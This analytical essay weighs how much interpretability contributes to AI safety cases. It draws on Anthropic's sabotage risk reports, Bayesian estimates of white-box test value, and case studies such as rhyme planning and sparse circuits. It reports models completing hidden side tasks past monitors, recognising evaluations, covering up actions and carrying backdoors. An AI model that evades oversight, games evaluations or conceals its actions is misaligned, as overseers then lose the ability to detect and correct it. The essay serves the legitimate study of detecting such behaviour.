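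Some researchers still want safety cases to rest mainly on interpretability. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that auditors, certifiers and insurers need causal evidence about a model's internals, and that developers should design models to provide it. For instance, an auditor might check that the circuits for detecting bias become active for every demographic group. This would require models made of separable, readable parts, and Sengupta and colleagues concede that current tools don't scale to frontier models. They also worry about "explanation theater", a compelling account of a model's workings that fails under scrutiny. This is especially dangerous in a safety case because a regulator may be unable to tell it from an accurate explanation.

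### What the published reports depend on

Anthropic published its first attempt in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose, and released it with an internal review and one by METR. In the report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. It argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 4 could not keep the side task out of its written reasoning.

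Anthropic writes that it made no significant use of the model's internals in that audit, so the conclusion rests on other evidence. It expects tools that examine internals to give firmer assurance that a model is not deliberately undermining its evaluations, and it would have hoped to rely on them more if it had not already released models of similar design and scale. The audit's use of reasoning text is another weakness. The tests for concealment all monitored reasoning in some form, but Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. An independent check on whether that text was honest would have strengthened the case.

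Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists interpretability as one of seven headings under the claim that the model could not have undermined its own assessment. In its Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them, and compares this to neuroscience's inability to rule out deception in people. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks this would probably have caught a misaligned goal that was active in a broad variety of situations, but does not think it likely that it would have caught misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers didn't study.

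In the same report, Anthropic also used steering for a more important purpose. It calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, and it ran most of the tests essential to its argument both with and without steering vectors meant to suppress that awareness.

Without the open-ended investigation, the claim would lose one of its seven headings, but the conclusion would still be supported. Removing the steering would weaken the case more, because it would leave the behavioural results open to the objection that the model was performing for the testers. Even then, the conclusion could probably be supported by the other evidence Anthropic used. This included records of real use, the model's ordinary mistakes, and SHADE-Arena, where Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected only 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic also found that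 paraphrasing the model's reasoning did not make it worse at mathematics, which is evidence against a hidden code in the text.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview had actively covered up what they were doing, and white-box tools helped Anthropic interpret some of these cases. Anthropic still did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence.

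The August 2026 Risk Report, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2, is the closest of these documents to a formal safety case. In it, Anthropic defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person would object to it after fully understanding it, perhaps with the help of "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Scheming while computing a single token would qualify, even if the token looked harmless. Anthropic is therefore making claims about a model's internal computations based mostly on evidence from its behavior.

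Anthropic divides the covered risk by kind of misalignment $k$, and factors each part:

$$R = \sum_k P_k \, H_k \, U_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of misalignment of kind $k$, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it occurs, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The three kinds are misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would show up only in particular ones. Most of the report argues that at least one factor in each product is small.

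Much of this depends on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around oversight. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on these claims, thezvi objects that the supporting evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Thezvi thinks readings from natural language autoencoders provide some reassurance on this point. Here again, internal evidence serves as a check on behavioural evidence.

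The published rating would probably have been the same without the interpretability evidence. The rating rose to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026), and Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". But Claim 1 would deserve less trust without that evidence, because it would then rest on tests that a covertly capable model might pass on purpose.

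Claim 1 also relies on reading what models write while they reason, which has its own problems. Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anthropic also argues that it would have noticed serious misbehaviour, but thezvi points out that it found the hacking incidents in its own evaluations only by searching retrospectively. Anthropic plans to make interpretability a meaningful part of its alignment assessments by the time its models reach its threshold for automated AI research, so the role of internal evidence should grow.

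Google DeepMind researchers published a similar argument about their company's models in 2025. They tested how well the models could evade oversight and how well they understood their own situation, and found no worrying level of either ability. Those tests were behavioural, so the argument doesn't depend on interpretability. It also includes no white-box evidence against the possibility that a model did badly on purpose.

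### What a clean result is worth

How much a white-box test can add depends on its error rates. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the prior probability that a model is misaligned is 5%, and that a test wrongly flags 5% of sound models. If the test catches a share $s$ of misaligned ones, then after a clean result

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05\,(1-s)}{0.05\,(1-s) + 0.95 \times 0.95}$$

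With $s$ at 60%, this is 0.02/0.9225, or about 2.2%. With $s$ at 95%, it is 0.0025/0.905, or about 0.3%. An alarm changes the probability of misalignment much more, raising it to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.0475), or 39%, if it comes from the weaker test and to 50% if it comes from the stronger one. Either alarm would justify a serious investigation, though it wouldn't prove misalignment.

A developer will normally have run behavioural tests first. Suppose those also catch 60% of misaligned models and flag 5% of sound ones, and that their false alarms are independent of the white-box test's. The last two rows below differ only in which misaligned models the white-box test catches, since it catches 60% of them in both.

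| Results | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|
| No tests yet | 5% |
| Clean behavioural tests | 2.2% |
| Clean white-box test as well, if it catches 60% of the models that behavioural tests miss | 0.9% |
| Clean white-box test as well, if it catches 10% of the models that behavioural tests miss | 2.1% |

In the last row, the white-box test adds almost nothing, although its overall detection rate is as good as before. A safety case therefore needs the detection rate among models that have already passed the behavioural tests, which studies of planted flaws rarely report.

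Activations exist only while a model processes an input, and auditors usually record them on the same scenarios they use for behavioural testing, so white-box and behavioural tests are likely to miss some of the same problems. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that no scenario contains, its behaviour will look normal and its activations may too. Anthropic did not expect its investigation of Opus 4.6 to catch this kind of misalignment. White-box tests are more likely to add evidence when an internal state affects the model's answers but isn't stated in them, such as a representation of the scenario as a possible test.

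Nobody knows the value of $s$ for a frontier model, and the exercises meant to estimate it are small. In one that Anthropic cites, a person using an automated auditor identified all three models that the company had trained to sabotage it and did not flag two benign ones. But a team that catches only 60% of saboteurs would still find all three 22% of the time, and a team that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both 25% of the time.

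### The difficulty of proving absence

A safety case usually needs a negative finding, for example that a model has no plan to deceive its developer. A tool that reads only part of the model can find such a plan but can't rule one out. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put coverage at about 3%.

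Let $\kappa$ be the chance that the dangerous feature is in the part that the tool covers. If auditors always recognise it there, and otherwise flag the model only by accident, at the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, then

$$s = \kappa + (1 - \kappa) \times 0.05$$

At 3% coverage, $s$ is about 8%, so a clean result lowers the 5% prior only to 4.9%. To catch 60% of misaligned models, the tool would need about 58% coverage. Counting features is a crude way to measure coverage, though, because dictionaries tend to capture common concepts before rare ones. A goal that influences everything the model does would therefore be easier to find than these figures imply, and a rarely used backdoor would be harder.

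Even full coverage would leave another problem, because circuit researchers often explain a replacement rather than the model itself. They train substitutes for some of the model's parts, made of readable dictionary entries, and trace how those entries influence one another. An error term makes up the difference between the substitutes' outputs and those of the original parts, but doesn't explain it. A regulator would need to know that the explanation also holds for the original model, and matching outputs don't establish this.

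Suppose a model contains a backdoor whose trigger appears once in ten million tokens of ordinary text. Researchers train the stand-in to reduce its average error, and copying the backdoor would barely reduce that average. The stand-in could match the original on every other token without learning the backdoor, and a complete and correct explanation of the stand-in would then not include it. The discrepancy would appear in the error term only if someone ran the trigger through both. Even where their outputs match, the two may compute them differently. Sengupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that the same behaviour can have several valid explanations.

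One way around this would be to deploy the stand-in. The explanation would then describe the system people use, and the unexplained remainder would be gone, along with anything hidden in it. But the stand-in would have to perform well enough to use, and existing explanations often lose much of the performance of even small parts of small models. A dictionary entry could also carry information that its label doesn't cover, for example in the exact strength of its activation, so a readable stand-in might still contain something nobody had read.

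### Reliable detection or one more signal

Amodei thinks these difficulties are worth attacking directly, because behaviour is a poor guide to deceit. He compares testing a model's honesty through conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but terrorists have a reason to lie. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, use training to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years. He feared that very powerful systems might arrive first, as early as 2026 or 2027. He wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release, but did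 not want governments to mandate scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should require.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied within weeks, in a personal capacity. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and he still saw the appeal, since a deceptive model can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. But he thought that people who made this argument held black-box methods to a higher standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their cleaner structure, and a capable model might learn to make its computations harder to read. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to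 rule it out, and he thought that failing to find misalignment was weak evidence of alignment.

Nanda's alternative was a portfolio in which each method catches some of what the others miss. Interpretability doesn't need to be the most accurate method, as long as it carries some signal and its errors are partly independent. With the earlier figures, a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to catch about 98% of misaligned models for a pass to lower the probability of misalignment from 5% to 0.1%. Five tests with the same false-alarm rate could achieve this by catching 60% each, if their errors were fully independent. But 23% of sound models would then fail at least one test, and a misaligned model that had learned to recognise evaluations might pass several for that same reason.

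His pessimism was mainly about superintelligent systems, and he thought imperfect tools could still add a lot of safety for earlier powerful systems. He also declined to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve if they worked on interpretability.

Later events have mostly supported Nanda's more modest view. He suggested using steering vectors to change a model's evaluation awareness, and Anthropic did so a few months later with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He also proposed using probes that need little compute as an early layer of monitoring, which Anthropic and Google now do. Anthropic says in its February 2026 report that it can't reach a definitive verdict from a model's internals, and natural language autoencoders still miss most planted motives in the hardest tests.

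Amodei's target is between a few weeks and about a year away, depending on how one reads "by 2027". Nothing in the published reports suggests that Anthropic is close to meeting it, although his longer bet, which runs into the 2030s, remains open. Meeting the target would not be enough for a safety case. A tool that found 60% of problems would detect "most" of them, but on the illustrative figures, a clean result from it would still leave a 2.2% chance of misalignment.

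The top-down tradition passes the safety-case test in a supporting role. Anthropic used steering vectors to check its behavioural tests, and its February 2026 argument would be weaker without them. The bottom-up tradition passes marginally at best, because none of these reports depends on a traced circuit, and removing the open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6 would not change the conclusion.

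## Scientific findings with no immediate use

Some researchers think a true finding is worth having even if it contributes nothing to a product, an audit or a safety case, because they value knowledge of how networks work for its own sake. Others value such findings because they may prove useful later. In a 2023 comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Potts lists fields that people once dismissed as obscure. Theoretical physics led to the atomic bomb, number theory made modern encryption possible, and information theory became the basis of digital communication. Neural networks are his most recent example.

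These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a field too early. But Potts chose only fields that proved useful, and the first use on his list was a weapon. Research can turn out to have no practical use, or it can be useful for something other than safety. Counting every true finding as a delivered safety result overlooks both possibilities.

### Galileo and the glassmakers

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers Google DeepMind's call for pragmatic interpretability with the history of Venetian glass. By 1600, the artisans of Murano were making flawless glass, grinding it into lenses, and selling spectacles. Bau credits this "Pragmatic Glassmaking" with roughly doubling the working lives of people who needed spectacles. In October 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it in Venice the following June, built his own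 within days, and soon improved the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold with lenses he ground from Murano glass. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical problem to solve, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

Bau thinks interpretability researchers are living through a similar moment. For most of history, humans were the only example of rational thought, and AI is a second example that researchers can take apart.

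A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, since he had long wrestled with the great scientific disputes of his time and hoped the telescope would shed light on them. Bau agreed and edited the post to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The corrected story supports something narrower than curiosity, because Galileo had an important question, rival answers, and an instrument that could produce evidence for one of them. The DeepMind team similarly says that explanations should make predictions that could turn out wrong.

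The analogy with Galileo's telescope has other weaknesses. The telescope came out of the spectacle trade, so practical work provided the tool for science. Galileo also had no deadline. Astronomy would have survived if somebody else had found Jupiter's moons thirty years later, but an insight into deceptive models is worth much less if it comes after such models exist. Later astronomers timed the moons' eclipses to work out longitude on land, but nobody in 1610 would have credited Galileo with delivering a better map.

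Bau divides his lab's research into detecting deception, helping people understand a world full of AI, and basic science. He considers the second the most important, so his argument isn't mainly about safety. The scientific questions he lists, such as what thinking and belief are, would be worth answering even if the answers never made a model safer. That is a reason to fund the work, but not to count it as a safety result.

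### Ambitious interpretability and its measures

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is slow and can mislead. A programmer using a proper debugger may notice several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, understanding a model's mechanisms could help when its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it is scheming.

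Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Someone who understands why a fix works has a better idea of which changes to the model would break it than someone who only knows that it works.

He also rejects the complaint that progress in this kind of research cannot be measured, and proposes two families of measures. One, feature quality, concerns the parts of a model. A researcher writes an explanation of when a feature is active, uses the explanation alone to predict the feature's activity on some text, and replaces the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured everything about the feature that mattered on that text.

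Circuit faithfulness concerns how the parts work together. The strict version uses causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about what information each part carries. Suppose the hypothesis is that a part's activation $a(x)$ depends on the input $x$ only through some property $p(x)$. The researcher then makes the replacement

$$a(x) \leftarrow a(x'), \qquad \text{with } x' \text{ drawn at random from inputs where } p(x') = p(x)$$

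For example, someone might think that one part of a code-writing model records only whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. To test this, they would replace that part's activation with one from an unrelated program whose string opened with the same mark. If the part also carries something else the model needs, such as the length of the string, performance will drop and the hypothesis will fail.

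Gao admits that the strongest measures researchers can devise give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing method. In practice, researchers use weaker measures and try to move gradually to stricter ones. Gao acknowledges that a team that adopts a stricter measure may do better work but have a less impressive number to publish, so he wants the field to value rigour more. A measure on which every method scores zero also can't show whether the weaker measures are leading in the right direction, and Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs suggests that they may not be.

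One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model absorbs much of the detail of the world it learned from, and no human mind can hold all of that. Gao could choose a weaker goal, that a person be able to answer any specific question about the model after enough study. But to be certain of even one answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might invalidate it. The remaining option is to settle for good but fallible arguments, and even those are hard to make because when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate. The reader asked why work with that aim should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

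The reader still wanted most of this research to continue and thought much of it was more likely than other work to apply to future systems. Gao himself writes that full understanding might not be possible, so the disagreement is mostly about the goal, and partial results have to be judged one at a time.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known recent finding comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

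To test this, they suppressed both features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed which word the model was likely to end on, but only when they intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the planning. More generally, they report that their circuit-tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

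Later work has confirmed the general idea more than the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replicated the rhyme result with natural language autoencoders, and *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and steered toward a different rhyme, and models with 8 to 14 billion parameters switched to it. They then removed the last word of the steered line and let the unsteered model finish it. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the rest of the line was often not enough to produce the new rhyme without steering.

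In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where three families of open models plan rhymes. In the largest model of each family, linear probes could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced these activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme and checked which rhyme the model produced.

| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Does replacing the activations there change the rhyme? |
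|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | In 63% of samples, at the best layer |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

Qwen and Llama kept relying on the last word of the first line. In Gemma, the influence moved from that word to the line break about halfway through the network, mostly through five attention heads. Replacing only what those heads carried from the rhyme word changed the rhyme in 57% of samples. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, with 20 samples each, and the 63% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. But that uncertainty is too small to explain the difference from the other two models. The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore not general to language models, or even to large ones.

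### From two dozen attention heads to twelve nodes

Gao compares two circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 Small identifies an indirect object, for example when it completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and they did not attempt to explain the MLP blocks.

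Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models to be easier to understand. During training on Python code, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it accurate, leaving a circuit. They removed a part by freezing it at its average value, which is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

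The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model still did the task almost perfectly when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, and performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

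A more complicated circuit decides how many square brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, roughly

$$\text{estimated depth} \propto \frac{\text{number of open brackets}}{\text{number of tokens so far}}$$

and it closes two brackets if the estimate passes a threshold. That is an odd way to count. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, which is enough, but the same two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the researchers had learned something about networks they had not taken apart.

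The comparison with 2022 favours the new method, because a model built to be simple is easier to explain than an existing model like GPT-2 Small. Gao acknowledges this difference but thinks the methods could extend to existing models. His team interpreted three circuits by hand, at about a day's work each, but had also chosen them because they looked simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in sparse models have a meaning that researchers can state, but that this is not true of ordinary models.

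### An explanation that needed two revisions

If full understanding is possible anywhere, it should be possible in tiny networks that do mathematics. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives a third. Clock arithmetic is a simple example. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, a network could turn both numbers into angles, 150° and 270°, and add them to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. It could then score each possible answer $c$ by

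$$2\cos\left(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c\right)$$

which is 2 for the right answer and about 1.73 for 1 o'clock or 3 o'clock.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do something similar for any group. The network represents elements $a$ and $b$ as matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer by

$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $\text{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the operation that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct result. Their main test was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and the evidence looked strong. The proposed formula accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. When they kept only that part of the outputs, the loss on new examples fell by 70%.

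Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023). They noticed that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, because it sorted the rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the first object to the fifth place. With enough such neurons, the network could identify the answer without multiplying any matrices. They tested this account with interventions too, and wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions.

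Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons combine. They replaced interventions with a tougher test, which requires an explanation to yield a proof about the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each question, they calculated how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network, and the most that the real network could differ from the idealised one. If the lead is 3 and the largest possible difference is 1, the real network must be right, but if the difference could be 4, the explanation doesn't prove whether the real network answers that question correctly.

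They tried this on 100 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Using their explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every question directly. For roughly half, they could prove nothing, and many of those networks turned out to work differently. They could prove nothing for any network using the explanation by Stander and colleagues, although this could partly reflect how Wu, Jaburi and colleagues translated it into a proof. They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network for which they knew that explanation was wrong and got similar results, which shows that a false explanation can pass an intervention test.

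*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later supported part of the original account. It proved that under idealised training each neuron almost always settles on one of the group's basic matrix representations, much as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The theorem covers two-layer networks trained on every possible question.

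This history gives reason to doubt that understanding current networks will help researchers understand AGI. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that networks of the same design learn different representations depending on their random starting points. If an explanation fits only half of 100 tiny networks trained in the same way, researchers can't assume that it will fit a system with a different design and far more parameters. General principles may still carry over even if particular circuits don't.

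### What later work did with the findings

The discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, led to a use that was not about safety. According to Orgad and colleagues, it influenced the design of Mamba by identifying an ability that earlier state-space models lacked. These models read text while updating a fixed-size memory $h$. In simplified form, the older and newer updates are

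$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t)\,x_t$$

In older state-space models, $A$ and $B$ are the same for every token $x_t$, so the model can't selectively keep a name and discard a comma. In Mamba they depend on the token, so the model can keep what it will need to recognise a repetition later. This is a real benefit from basic research, but it improved the architecture without making it safer.

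Another finding is closer to a safety use. Ma and Rui recount how researchers discovered that a transformer trained on the board game Othello represents the state of the board. Others later showed that this representation is linear and can be edited. The result had no use outside Othello, but the steering vectors that suppress a model's awareness of being tested depend on the same property. The Othello work added to the evidence that directions in the activations are worth looking for, but crediting it with those vectors would be too generous, since steering might well have developed without it.

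Single cases like these are easy to cherry-pick. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for influence more systematically. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around everything published at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, from 2018 to 2023. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and sorted several hundred influential papers by theme.

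Papers on interpretability and analysis received more citations than papers in most other areas, mostly from outside their own area. But the most influential ones were usually cited as background, and less often as a source of methods. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from other areas that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and over 33% proposed a new method. Interpretability had less influence on the most-cited papers from other areas, as 28 of the top 50 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Most survey respondents thought progress since 2019 would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than outsiders did.

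Orgad and colleagues describe the influence as mainly conceptual, meaning few citations credit interpretability with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers. The study can't settle the question for safety, because it counts any analysis of how models behave as part of the field and leaves out the forum posts and company blogs where much circuit research appears. It also measures influence on other research, and a paper can be influential without making any model safer.

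### Minimum conditions for credit

Knowledge should count as a delivered safety result if it meets three conditions. The finding has to hold under intervention, which excludes information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, like the rhymes at the line break in Qwen and Llama. Given the experience with group operations, the intervention should be a test that a rival explanation would fail. The finding also has to predict something new, so that researchers can't just fit an explanation to results they already have. Barez and colleagues report similar calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

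Finally, the finding has to bear on a specific safety question, such as whether a model can settle on an outcome before writing any sign of it. The answer to that question affects how far anyone can rely on reading a model's output. Saying that the finding may help us understand deception one day is too vague to meet this requirement.

| Finding | True under intervention | Predicts something new | Named safety question | Credit |
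|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme planning | Yes, in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B | Yes, a planned word from one poem affects the ending of another | Can a model settle on an outcome before writing any sign of it? | Delivered, narrowly |
| Sparse circuits | Yes, but not under causal scrubbing | Yes, failures on long lists, including in ordinary models | None yet | Investment |
| Group operations | Only for about half of the networks | Partly | None | Investment |
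| Test awareness reduces misbehaviour | Probably, though the vectors may have other effects | Yes, suppressing it revealed misbehaviour | Can developers trust a good result on an alignment test? | Delivered, provisionally |

The rhyme result passes because it gives a positive answer to its question, at least for one line of verse. A couplet is harmless, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism supports a long deception. But *What's the plan?* connects implicit planning to a known problem with written reasoning. When researchers bias a model toward a wrong answer, it often writes reasoning to justify that answer, so it must have considered the answer first.

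Sparse circuits meet every condition except the last, and Gao and colleagues suggest how they might meet that one too. They think a sparse model could learn to imitate a frontier model on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception, and that the resulting circuits could support a safety case. The networks that learned group operations are further from any safety question. The history of their explanations is more relevant, because an auditor who wants to rely on a circuit needs to know that a wrong explanation can pass both ablation tests and peer review.

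Ngo would presumably object that the last condition penalises discoveries whose importance nobody can see yet. It does delay credit for them, but a finding can move from investment to delivered result once someone shows what it is good for. Funders can support research like Gao's before then because it might prove useful, as long as they don't describe it as having already made models safer.

Bottom-up research passes the knowledge test with its work on planning, although most of its discoveries are still valuable mainly for what they may lead to. Top-down research passes provisionally. Its steering experiments showed that a model's awareness of being tested can hide misbehaviour, but they did not show exactly what the steering vectors change inside the model.
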